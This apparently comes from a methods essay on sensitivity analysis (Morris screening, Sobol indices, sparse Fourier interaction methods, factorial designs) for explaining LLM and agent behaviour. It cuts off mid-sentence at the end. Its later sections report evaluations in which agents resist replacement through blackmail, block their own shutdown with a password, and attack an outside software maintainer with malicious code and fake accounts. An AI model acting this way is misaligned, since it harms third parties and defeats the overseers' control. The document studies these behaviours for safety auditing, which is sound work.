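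A trained network may also fail to learn the rule behind the data, or learn interactions that the rule does not contain. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) therefore runs each test twice, first with the true function as the model and then with models trained on noisy samples from it. Errors in the first run can come only from the attribution method. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) varies the dependence between features separately from the strength of their interactions, which would help to show whether dependence or interaction causes a method to fail. However, it excludes data sets in which more than 60% of the columns are on/off, and facts in a prompt are on/off features.

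*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests methods against known interactions in a setting closer to real language models. It takes the answers that three models gave when prompted with different personas and shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount. Any interaction that a method reports without these shifts is a false alarm, and when shifts are present, the benchmark measures how many the method finds and how many of its reports are correct. The background noise is realistic, but the researchers still chose the interactions.

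### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can reveal how a model behaves near a particular input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the score. Their theorems concern attributions with two properties:

- *Complete* attributions sum to the difference between the score for the input and the average score over the baseline distribution.
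- *Linear* attributions give a feature in a sum of single-feature functions the same value that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for such methods, no rule based only on a feature's attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing about the model's behaviour near the input. The proof requires a continuous feature, a baseline distribution that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions.

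For a model *f* with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness makes the attribution equal to *f*(1) − *f*(0). Two models with the same values at 0 and 1 therefore get the same attribution, even if one is rising at 1 and the other is falling. Linearity extends the example to models with more features, because the other features can contribute nothing.

In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on the images. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found in *Regional Explanations* that Shapley values for single inputs can fail to reliably identify locally important features, even when the features are independent and the values are computed exactly.

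The example above needs only a single bend in the curve, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the result of Bilodeau and colleagues is unsurprising because a linear summary can't capture a highly nonlinear model. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead.

The theorems as stated do not cover μ* or total indices, because neither is complete. In XOR, for example, the μ* values sum to 2, although the score never exceeds 1. μ* is still linear in this weak sense, because when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, a feature's elementary effects depend only on its own function. The total index lacks this property only because it is divided by the total variance.

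The negative conclusion still applies to both measures. They have no sign, so they cannot show whether raising a feature would raise the score. They also cannot show whether the score responds to a feature near a particular input. In a model with one feature, the total index is 1 for every curve that isn't flat everywhere, including curves that are flat around that input. Stretching such a curve vertically can also give it any positive μ*.

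A total Sobol index of exactly zero means that the score does not depend on the feature anywhere the perturbation distribution reaches, except possibly on inputs with zero probability. A Shapley value or an Integrated Gradients attribution of zero does not guarantee this, because effects can cancel, as in XOR. The guarantee applies to the true index, and an estimate from a small sample can be zero by chance. An investigator can also restrict the distribution to the neighbourhood of interest, and a positive total index then shows that the feature matters there.

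A positive index over a wide distribution guarantees only that the input matters in some scenarios. The shutdown announcement has a total index of 0.66, yet adding it to the ordinary situation changes nothing. To find out whether the announcement matters in a particular scenario, the investigator can add it to that scenario and run the agent again.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach of defining the question precisely and then querying the model. The number of queries needed rises quickly when many features may change together. For example, an investigator may want to detect a 1% change in the score when features vary by up to 5%, assuming that the score can't change faster than the features do. By their formula, five queries detect such an effect with 92% probability when a single feature varies. When ten features vary jointly, they estimate that a success rate above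 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

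## How much of a language model's behaviour lies in interactions?

In published measurements, interactions account for anywhere from about 13% of the variance, for irrelevant details in a prompt, to over 60%, for questions that require the model to combine several sentences. If a model's behaviour were nearly a sum of single-feature effects, total indices would add little to first-order indices, and the one-at-a-time tests that need the fewest model runs would find almost everything that matters.

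### Every combination of ten details

*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) studies how irrelevant details in a prompt affect a model's answer. In one experiment, the prompt listed ten animals as the model's favourite things and then asked whether it preferred the number 5 or 7. Each slot in the list had two possible animals, picked at random from a pool of 2,500. This gives ten two-level features and 1,024 possible lists, few enough to run them all. The score was the log-odds of answering 5 instead of 7. The researchers read it directly from the model's logits, the raw numbers that determine the probability of each next word, so it contained no sampling noise.

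They repeated this with 16 sets of animals. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, single-slot effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average. Adding interactions between pairs of slots brought the total to 96.8%, which leaves 3.2% for all larger interactions. For Llama-3.1-8B, single slots and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. The pattern was similar for lists of 12 and 14 animals, and for a list of ten sentences that each had one paraphrase.

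A broader test covered 16 open models in 12 settings. Each setting combined one of four kinds of irrelevant detail (animals, metadata, paraphrases or typing errors) with one of three questions. There were too many combinations to run, so Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran 12,000 random prompts for each model in each setting and fitted an additive model, with one coefficient for each option in each slot. The additive model explained a median of about 75% of the variance on held-out prompts, and the middle 90% of results lay between 54% and 93%.

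Interactions account for only part of the missing quarter. In the animal settings, the additive model has about 2,000 coefficients (200 animals in ten positions), and errors in estimating them also lower the held-out figure.

Rewording the text around the animal list shifted the log-odds by a constant but hardly changed their slope against the summed animal effects, so the wording and the list barely interacted. But the additive model generally predicted less well when an animal could appear twice in a list, which never happened in the prompts used to fit it. The small interaction share therefore holds only for the kinds of prompt the researchers sampled. There was also little reason to expect mentions of two irrelevant animals to interact.

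### Why squared Fourier coefficients are Sobol terms

Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculated the exact shares with a Fourier transform for on/off features. For a set *S* of features, give each scenario the sign +1 if an even number of the features in *S* are present, and −1 if the number is odd. The Fourier coefficient is

*F*(*S*) = the average, over all scenarios, of score × sign.

For the imaginary agent, the mean score is 0.45 with the shutdown announcement (A) and 0.05 without it, so *F*(A) = (0.05 − 0.45)/2 = −0.20. The password (B) has the same coefficient, time pressure (C) has −0.03, and the pair AB has +0.20. Their squares, 0.0400, 0.0400, 0.0009 and 0.0400, equal the parts of the agent's variance given by the functional ANOVA.

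This works for any score if each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. The sign for *S* averages to zero over any feature in *S*, because switching that feature reverses it. This is the property that made the functional ANOVA terms uncorrelated, and *F*(*S*) times the sign is the term for *S*. Since the sign squared is always 1, the variance of this term is *F*(*S*)². With *V* as the score's variance,

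Sobol index of *S* = *F*(*S*)² / *V*,

total index of *i* = Σ *F*(*S*)² / *V*, summed over all sets *S* that contain *i*.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists the second sum, before division by *V*, as "influence". Its conversion table also includes the Banzhaf value from game theory, −2*F*({*i*}), which equals Morris's μ and is 0.40 for A.

In the same table, the Shapley value uses only the coefficients of sets with an odd number of features, so it misses the XOR of two features, whose only nonzero coefficient besides the constant is that of the pair.

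The best additive fit to a model's outputs on randomly masked inputs explains a share of the variance equal to the sum of the first-order indices. Any study that reports this share has therefore measured how much of the model's behaviour does not come from interactions.

### When the answer depends on several sentences

*SPEX* reports fits of this kind for judging film reviews, for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and for DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting or sorting the facts in a paragraph. The score for reviews was DistilBERT's logit for "positive". For the other two tasks, it was a logarithmic measure of how likely Llama-3.2-3B was to give its original answer with some words or sentences masked. The table shows the average share of variance explained.

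| Task | Features | Single features | With pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

In the shortest HotpotQA inputs, single sentences explain 38% of the variance, so about 62% lies in interactions. Sampling error can't account for much of this, because the fits used over 16,000 masks for at most 15 sentences. For the longer inputs, even SPEX leaves much of the variance unexplained, so the extra variance it explains over the additive fit is only a rough minimum for the share due to interactions.

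Both experiments used logarithmic scores, so the choice of scale probably doesn't explain the contrast with the animal lists. The tasks are a more likely reason, since a question that needs two facts resembles AND, and a text that states the same fact twice resembles OR. The size of the changes may also matter, because masking a whole sentence changes the input much more than swapping one animal for another, and any smooth function is nearly additive over small enough changes.

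SHAP values predicted masked scores far worse than the additive fit did. On the short HotpotQA inputs, their share of variance explained was −1.09, so predicting the average score every time would have been better. Interactions alone don't explain this result, since another additive model reached 0.38. Shapley values divide up one change in the score, and their definition doesn't guarantee that they predict the scores of partly masked inputs well.

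### Recovering interactions by name

An interaction share does not show which features interact, and searching for them directly is infeasible for long inputs. A text of 100 words has over 75 million sets of five words. Sparse Fourier methods avoid this search by assuming that only a few coefficients are large.

The imaginary agent can illustrate the idea. First run only the four scenarios in which C has the same value as A. The transform of these four scores cannot distinguish A from C, so it returns sums of coefficients:

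- *F*(A) + *F*(C) = −0.23
- *F*(AB) + *F*(BC) = 0.20

In the four scenarios where C has the opposite value to A, every coefficient that includes C enters the sums with its sign reversed. The second sum is still 0.20, so the interaction must be AB, because BC would have given −0.20. The first sum becomes −0.17, which gives *F*(A) = −0.20 and *F*(C) = −0.03.

These eight runs cover every scenario, so the method saves no runs here, but with hundreds of features it needs far fewer runs than there are scenarios. In its main setting, *SPEX* uses blocks of 256 masks, and each block mixes all the coefficients into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient. The algorithm then repeats each block with certain features flipped, and the pattern of sign changes shows which features the large coefficient involves.

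SPEX chooses which features to flip using an error-correcting code, a technique from data transmission. The number of repeats then grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas flipping one feature at a time would take a repeat for every feature. The code also tolerates some noise from the small coefficients in the same sum. After identifying a coefficient, the algorithm subtracts it from every sum that includes it and rechecks the sums that contained more than one such coefficient. With settings meant for interactions of up to about five features, this takes 21,504 queries for 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992.

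Butler and colleagues reduced the number of queries about tenfold by using another regularity. In a film-review task and an image-captioning task, when they dropped one feature from each of the largest interactions, over 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest. Their method, ProxySPEX, queries the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to predict the scores. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 of these were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

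The regularity holds for AND, because the agent's coefficients for A, B and AB are all the same size. It fails for XOR, where the pair has a large coefficient and the single features have none. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when the trees performed poorly on an artificial function built from ten random five-feature XOR-type terms. An auditor who uses ProxySPEX therefore assumes that when a set of features has a large interaction, smaller subsets of it also have noticeable coefficients.

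A rule that is simple to state can have many nonzero Fourier coefficients. If a probability rises by 0.80 only when all four conditions hold, the rule has 15 non-constant coefficients of size 0.05. A further conversion combines them into a single AND term of 0.80. With ten conditions, there would be 1,023 non-constant coefficients, each smaller than 0.001, and the assumption that only a few are large would fail.

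*SPEX* gives an example in which GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, answers a modified trolley puzzle. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

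This explanation is plausible but hard to check. For HotpotQA, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and in one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations only list the sentences and don't record how they combine, so they can confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model uses them jointly. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

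### Interactions that change with the template

Even a correctly identified interaction may disappear when the prompt's format changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* treats the words of multiple-choice questions as features and uses the log-odds of the correct answer as the score. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template barely affected the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", which went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

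When such a change altered the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% kept a similar strength. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In tests on 50 open models, instability was lower in models that were instruction-tuned, larger, or dense (using the whole network for every word), and when the prompt included worked examples. These factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words, although interactions between many words were the least stable.

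These findings concern instability, so they don't contradict the small interaction shares reported by Boix-Adsera and Tessler. The sensitivity measure divides each change by the size of the interaction, so a small interaction that reverses counts as much as a large one that does.

Part of the instability may also come from arithmetic. An AND interaction between four words is calculated by adding and subtracting 16 scores. If the new template shifts each score by a small independent amount, the standard deviation of the interaction's shift is four times that of a single score's. Interactions between more words would therefore look less stable even if the template only added noise. *SPEX* uses Fourier coefficients partly because they don't amplify noise in this way.

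A safer design includes the template among the features. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, did something similar with a political questionnaire, sampling 300 of the 134,400 possible combinations of eight factors, such as language, instructions and answer format. They split the variance of the political scores into randomness in the answers, single-factor effects and a remainder that includes interactions. They acknowledge that their design cannot identify all the interactions. Estimating every pairwise interaction would take about 700 coefficients, more than the 300 combinations sampled.

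### The same behaviour on two scales

The amount of interaction also depends on the scale of the score, as the earlier section on Morris screening showed for σ. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour are

−4 + 3A + 3B.

Suppose two features each add 3 to the log-odds of a behaviour, which are −4 with neither feature present. The features do not interact on the log-odds scale, but they do on the probability scale. The probability of the behaviour is 0.018 with neither feature, 0.269 with either one alone and 0.881 with both, so the interaction is 0.881 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.018 = 0.36. If the effects added up on the probability scale, the two features together would produce the behaviour 52% of the time instead of 88%.

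This interaction accounts for only 8% of the variance in the probability when each feature is present half the time. A small share of the variance can therefore hide a large error about the worst case.

The interaction's share of the variance grows when the behaviour is rarer to begin with. If the log-odds are −8 + 4A + 4B, the probabilities are 0.0003, 0.018, 0.018 and 0.50, and the interaction accounts for 30% of the variance, close to the one third for a pure AND. Features that are additive in log-odds can thus look like a dangerous combination in probability. The 87.3% for Qwen2.5-7B is a share of the variance in log-odds, so it doesn't show that the probability of an answer is also nearly additive.

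Some interactions remain on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. For example, the agent's announcement has a large effect with the password and none without it, whereas additivity would require the same effect in both cases. XOR is an even clearer example, because changing one feature reverses the effect of the other. An investigator can look for these interactions by checking whether a feature's effect disappears or reverses when another feature changes.

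For a safety audit, probability is usually the right scale, because it determines how often harm occurs. Log-odds are more useful for testing whether the model combines its inputs in a simple way. Raw logits can mislead in either case. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) ran small models on 500 questions from each of several datasets with 12 prompt templates. For all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variance in the logits than the question did. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a template could explain much of this variance with little effect on the model's answers.

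### Sobol indices for parts of the model

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) apply Sobol-style indices to the components of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They replace a component's output with its output on a similar prompt and put the average squared change in the score into Jansen's formula for the total index. For a second index, they replace the output with zeros.

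The difference between the two indices ranked an early component of GPT-2 small first of 24 for recalling facts, while standard importance measures ranked it between ninth and thirteenth. Replacing the component's output with its output on another prompt changed the score more than twice as much as deleting it. Guo and colleagues note that they vary internal activations, not input features. Their method therefore requires access to the model's internals, and a high index for a component does not identify which part of the prompt is responsible for an answer. Both indices are total indices, so they don't separate a component's own effect from its interactions.

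## What would a study of a harmful agent action look like?

No published study appears to have used Morris screening or Sobol indices to explain refusals, harmful compliance or misconduct by agents. The closest study to use both methods is *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026), which uses them to find the structural features of a text that most affect how well two models recognise names in it. The closest design to a study of agent misconduct is the political questionnaire of Debevc and colleagues, who computed each expected score from the probabilities a model assigned to the four possible answers. An investigator cannot do this for an agent that takes dozens of actions, and has to run it repeatedly and count how often it misbehaves.

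The direct evidence on harmful actions comes from safety evaluations that change the facts of a scenario and compare rates of misconduct. Most of these evaluations change one fact at a time.

### Evaluations that vary the facts

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) studies agents that break ethical constraints to stay useful or keep running. In one scenario, an agent discovers a data breach, and reporting it would endanger a $1.2 billion contract. The agent has three legitimate tools and three harmful ones, and the score is the share of runs that end with the final harmful tool. Over 16 scenarios, with 25 runs of each, the ten models' scores ranged from 22% to 98%.

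The researchers then varied five factors for one model, Qwen3-235B: the stakes, how strongly the environment resists harmful actions, whether the prompt states the agent's goal explicitly, which ethical framework the prompt recommends, and who is liable for the outcome. They changed one factor at a time from a baseline with a misconduct rate of 70.3%. The rate fell to 44.2% when the prompt left the goal implicit and to 57.6% when the agent was liable. It rose to 98.7% when the prompt recommended a utilitarian framework.

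This experiment covered 11 of the 216 possible combinations of factors, and on its own it can't show any interactions. An earlier experiment used the same model with a stricter baseline, in which the environment blocked harmful tools instead of only warning about them. In that experiment, the utilitarian framework lowered the rate by 22.9 percentage points instead of raising it by 28.4, and low stakes lowered it by 11.3 points instead of raising it by 17.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the environment's resistance changes the effects of the other factors.

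These reversals look like strong interactions, but the two experiments also disagree where their settings were the same.

| Environment's response to harmful tools | Earlier experiment | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks them | 79.7% | 64.1% |
| Warns strongly, then allows them | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| Warns mildly, then allows them | 93.5% | 98.7% |

Replacing blocking with mild warnings raised the rate by 14 points in one experiment and by 35 in the other, although nothing else was supposed to differ. That unexplained 21-point gap makes the 29-point reversal for stakes unconvincing. The 51-point reversal for the utilitarian framework is harder to dismiss, but a proper test would run all the settings together in random order. If each of the 11 settings had 400 runs, as in the main results, the same total would have been enough for 20 runs of each of the 216 combinations.

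Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments of 2025 came closer to varying inputs jointly. They gave 16 models a harmless business goal in a fictional company and tested two threats: a plan to replace the agent, and a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail, and either threat alone could be enough. The interaction between two such threats can be calculated from the rates of harmful action with neither threat, each alone, and both. If either threat is enough, the interaction is negative, as in a logical OR.

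### Sixteen clarifications that changed nothing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, varied many more facts after an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had access to the real internet during a simulated hacking exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and created fake accounts to push the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

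Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the agent's transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and wrote 16 edits clarifying facts, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise or that an attack would affect real people. Each run included a random selection of the edits. The number selected was an even number from 0 to 16, with 25 runs for each number, or 225 per model.

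Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Every elementary effect in such data is zero, and the Sobol indices are undefined because the outcome doesn't vary. A seventeenth edit, a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. The researchers tested it only with the other 16 in place, so its effect alone is unknown.

The score may have stayed constant partly because of where the replays started. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 9 of the 43 original runs. The replays began late in the worst of these, after the model had committed to the attack. The facts that led it to attack came earlier, and varying them would require starting the task from the beginning.

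Several other models attacked in some replays but not others, so their scores did vary. Järviniemi and colleagues report results by the number of edits, but random selection would also make it possible to estimate each edit's average effect. With 225 runs, the standard error of each estimate would be up to about eight percentage points. That is far too few runs to estimate all 120 pairwise interactions as well, which would mean fitting 137 coefficients to 225 yes-or-no outcomes.

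### Choosing the score

Suppose an investigator wants to explain why the imaginary agent used a password to block its shutdown, and can vary twelve facts about the scenario. The simplest score is the share of runs in which the agent makes one particular tool call. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score in 20 scenarios where an agent may write a harmful goal into its memory for a later agent to carry out. A program can detect the call without a judge, and the harmful tools only log it. The paper also rates each scenario's harm on a ten-point scale. An investigator should keep the harm rating separate from the share of runs, because averaging the two would make a frequent minor offence look like a rare disaster.

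Asking the agent whether the action would be wrong takes less compute than running it, but its answers can be a poor guide to what it does. With about four edits in the summary, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. A Sobol analysis of those answers would have identified some edits as influential even though none of them affected the attacks.

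The investigator should run a small pilot to check that the rate is not close to 0% or 100%. If it is, the investigator can start the scenario earlier or score a preparatory step. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish five stages of attack in a second evaluation, from investigating an outside target to delivering malicious code. A model that never reaches the last stage may still vary in how often it reaches the third.

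The investigator needs a second score for whether the agent suspects it is being tested. In that evaluation, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Das and colleagues discard runs in which the agent's private reasoning shows such suspicion. Doing so could bias a study of causes, because one of the facts may itself arouse suspicion. If a conveniently placed password makes the agent wary, discarding the wary runs leaves an unrepresentative sample of the scenarios that contain a password. The investigator would do better to keep every run and also calculate the facts' effects on suspicion.

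### Choosing the facts and their frequencies

The first four facts could be the shutdown announcement, the password, time pressure and the ban on using passwords. The evaluations above suggest five more: an explicitly stated goal, a notice that the agent is liable, high stakes, a record of failed attempts, and a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's plans. The last three could be active monitoring, a supervisor who answers questions, and a permitted way to finish the task.

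Each fact needs a fixed passage for "present" and a neutral passage of similar length for "absent", so a program can assemble any of the 4,096 scenarios. Wang and colleagues instead put the level of the stakes into the instructions for generating a scenario, so changing the stakes could also change unrelated details. The investigator should read a sample of the assembled scenarios for contradictions and replace any fact that makes sense only when another is present.

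If each combination of input features gets 20 runs, researchers can use a different version of the surrounding story for each run, changing the names, companies and wording. This makes the results depend less on one prompt template without adding runs. Using the same 20 versions for every combination keeps the comparisons fair.

Including each fact half the time is best for discovering effects, but the resulting indices are a poor guide to ordinary use. If the announcement and the password each occurred 1% of the time, the announcement's total index would fall from 0.66 to 0.07, and time pressure's would rise from 0.007 to 0.93. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, recompute indices for altered input distributions by reweighting existing runs. An investigator can do the same here and report one set of indices for the test scenarios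 and another for the best guess at how often each fact occurs in real use.

### What it costs to try everything

The table compares the number of agent runs for three designs, with 20 runs of each scenario. Morris screening uses 20 trajectories, and the Sobol design uses *N* = 512.

| On/off facts | Morris screening | Sobol design | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,800 | 81,920 | 1,280 |
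| 8 | 3,600 | 102,400 | 5,120 |
| 12 | 5,200 | 143,360 | 81,920 |
| 16 | 6,800 | 184,320 | 1,310,720 |
| 20 | 8,400 | 225,280 | 20,971,520 |

Twelve on/off facts give only 4,096 possible scenarios, so trying every combination takes little more than half as many runs as the Sobol design's 7,168. The Sobol design must therefore repeat some scenarios. Redrawing an on/off fact leaves it unchanged half the time, which makes about 3,072 of the rows identical to their originals. Reusing the earlier scores for those rows would cut the Sobol design to about 4,096 runs, the same number as the full set, but those runs would still repeat some scenarios and miss others.

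Running every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design, also reveals every interaction among the facts, not only first-order and total indices, and lets the investigator recalculate the indices for any frequencies. With these settings, it needs fewer runs than the plain Sobol design for up to twelve facts, and fewer than Morris screening for up to seven.

The experiment is still large. If each run were allowed 50 turns, as in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, 81,920 runs would take up to 4.1 million turns, compared with up to 11,250 for the 225 replays of one model.

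Sensitivity analysts commonly screen first, which would take far fewer runs here. Morris screening might take 5,200 runs and leave six facts, and testing all 64 combinations of those six would take another 1,280 runs.

Screening can wrongly discard a fact that has an effect only in a rare combination with others. If the harmful action requires four facts together, each has an effect in one trajectory out of eight on average, and a given fact has a 7% chance of showing no effect in any of the 20 trajectories. If the action requires six facts, the chance is 53%. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an adaptive version of Morris screening that reduces this risk by taking extra samples for the inputs that seem unimportant.

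### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design runs only part of the full set of combinations, chosen to keep the facts balanced against one another so that every run contributes to the estimate of every effect. With fewer runs, however, the design cannot distinguish some effects from each other.

The imaginary agent's first three facts show how this happens. Of the eight scenarios, run only the four with an odd number of facts present:

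| Scenario | Probability of the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Announcement only | 0.02 |
| Password only | 0.02 |
| Time pressure only | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.88 |

The average is 0.45 with the announcement and 0.05 without it. The difference of 0.40 is correct, as is the difference for the password. For time pressure, the averages are 0.48 and 0.02, which suggests an effect of 0.46, but the true effect is 0.06. In these four scenarios, time pressure is present exactly when the announcement and the password are both present or both absent. The design therefore adds their interaction to the effect of time pressure (statisticians call such effects aliased), and the least important fact appears to have the largest effect.

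Half of eight scenarios is too few to avoid this problem, but a study with twelve facts can use a larger design. The investigator runs all 256 combinations of eight facts and sets each of the other four by a rule, such as "present when an odd number of these five facts are present". With well-chosen rules, a single fact's effect is aliased only with interactions among five or more facts, and a pair's interaction only with interactions among four or more. The design can estimate all 12 single effects and all 66 pairwise interactions if interactions among four or more facts are small.

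At 20 runs per scenario, the fractional design takes 5,120 runs, slightly fewer than Morris screening with 20 trajectories, and it estimates the announcement's average effect more precisely. It compares 2,560 runs that include the announcement with 2,560 that do not, which gives a standard error of at most 0.014. Morris screening estimates the effect from 20 starting points, with a standard error of about 0.09 even before counting the randomness of the agent's answers. The fractional design also shows that the announcement interacts with the password, whereas Morris's σ shows only that it interacts with some feature.

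For a dozen on/off facts, the fractional design is the better first experiment. Morris screening becomes more attractive as the list grows, because the number of scenarios it needs rises in proportion to the number of facts, while the number of pairs rises roughly with the square. With 100 facts, separating the effects of all 4,950 pairs takes at least 5,051 scenarios, while 20 Morris trajectories take 2,020.

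The fractional design can give misleading results when large interactions exist. Suppose the unsafe action becomes 80 percentage points more likely only when four facts are all present. Each pair among the four then has an average interaction of 0.20. For about a third of the possible sets of four, the design also produces a false interaction of that size, positive or negative, between two facts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. The investigator can identify the false pair by running a second set of 256 scenarios with a suitable rule reversed, which changes the sign of the false interaction and leaves the genuine ones unchanged, as in the sparse Fourier methods.

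### Following up and confirming

If the 256 scenarios suggest that six facts matter, the next experiment tests all 64 combinations of those six, which takes another 1,280 runs. The other six facts should vary at random instead of staying absent, in case one of them also matters. This experiment shows directly whether the behaviour requires two facts or four, and whether a ban on using passwords works under every condition or only some.

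The last step tests the finding on scenarios that weren't used to produce it. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar but larger test of eight models on 100 new simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and two models never did. Because the exercises differed in many ways at once, these rates show that the behaviour wasn't limited to one incident, but not which facts cause it.

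For the imaginary agent, the investigator could write 100 new scenarios in different companies, each in four versions: with the announcement, the password, both, or neither. Running each version five times takes 2,000 runs and brings the whole programme to 8,400, about a tenth of the full factorial. The investigator should write down the predicted interaction of 0.80 before starting these runs. A result near 0.80 would support the explanation in a wide range of settings. If the average were 0.40 because the interaction appeared in only half the scenarios, the interaction would also require some fact that the first list left out.

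## What goes wrong when the behaviour is rare or the model's answers are random?

Rare behaviour contributes little to the variance of a score, and random answers add variance that no feature causes. Suppose the shutdown announcement (A) and the password (B) each appear in 1% of the imaginary agent's scenarios, and time pressure (C) appears in half of them. As the previous section noted, C has an index of 0.93 and A has a total index of only 0.07. Yet the agent is likely to misbehave only when A and B occur together.

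### Why variance favours common effects

An effect of size *s* that occurs in a share *p* of scenarios adds *s*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. For time pressure this is 0.06² × 0.25 = 0.0009. A and B occur together in one scenario in 10,000, so their joint effect adds about 0.80² × 0.0001 = 0.000064. The joint effect's squared size is 178 times that of time pressure, but its *p*(1 − *p*) is 2,500 times smaller because it is so rare. The two effects would add the same variance if A and B occurred together in about one scenario in 700.

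A simple average gives rare effects even less weight. Time pressure raises the agent's overall rate of misconduct by 3 percentage points, and the combination raises it by 0.008. A team that wants fewer incidents next month should therefore start with time pressure, but this ranking misleads a team that wants to know whether any situation makes the agent dangerous.

Sampling adds to the problem because Jansen's formula registers A's effect only in rows where B is present and A changes, about 2 rows in 10,000. With *N* = 1,000, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains no such row, and A's estimated total index is then exactly zero. If it contains one, the estimate is three to five times too high.

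### Combinations that screening misses

Morris screening gives each fact's two levels equal weight, so it readily detects the effects of a pair like A and B, but it can miss larger combinations. If the unsafe action requires five conditions, a given condition has an effect at only one starting point in 16, so the chance that ten trajectories never show it is (15/16)¹⁰, or 52%. With four trajectories, the lower end of the range of 4 to 10 that Iooss and Lemaître cite, the chance is 77%. Reducing it to 1% takes 72 trajectories.

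The chance of missing all five conditions in ten trajectories is lower, at 13%. But a trajectory that reaches the dangerous scenario shows an effect for at most two of the five: the one whose addition completes the combination and the one whose removal breaks it. Screening is therefore likely to identify only some of the conditions. If the investigator then discards the features with a μ* of zero and leaves them absent from later experiments, the behaviour will not occur in those experiments.

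*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* says that Morris's method is at a disadvantage when factors interact. The size of the disadvantage depends on the number of conditions. With two conditions, the chance that ten trajectories miss a given one is about one in 1,000.

### Working back from a known failure

An investigator who already has a scenario in which the agent misbehaves can remove facts from it one at a time. With twelve facts, this takes 13 scenarios, including the original. If five of the facts are jointly necessary, removing any one of them stops the behaviour, so if the scores have no noise, the investigator is certain to find all five.

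Removing facts one at a time explains only the failure at hand. It can't find a different combination of facts that leads to the same action, or a missing fact that would have prevented it. It also misses redundant causes. If either of two facts is enough to cause the failure, removing just one changes nothing, so neither looks like a cause. The investigator can partly fix this by keeping out each fact whose removal makes no difference before testing the next. One of the two facts then remains, but which one depends on the order of testing. Somebody also has to find the failure first, through an incident, deliberate attempts to provoke a failure, or random search.

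### Indices for the failure itself

Engineers who study floods and collapsing structures also care about events that almost never happen. Their usual remedy is to replace the score with a failure indicator, which is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, and to compute Sobol indices for that. As *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* puts it for the river model, the question changes from which inputs influence the water level to which inputs influence whether a flood occurs. With failure probability *p*, the first-order index becomes

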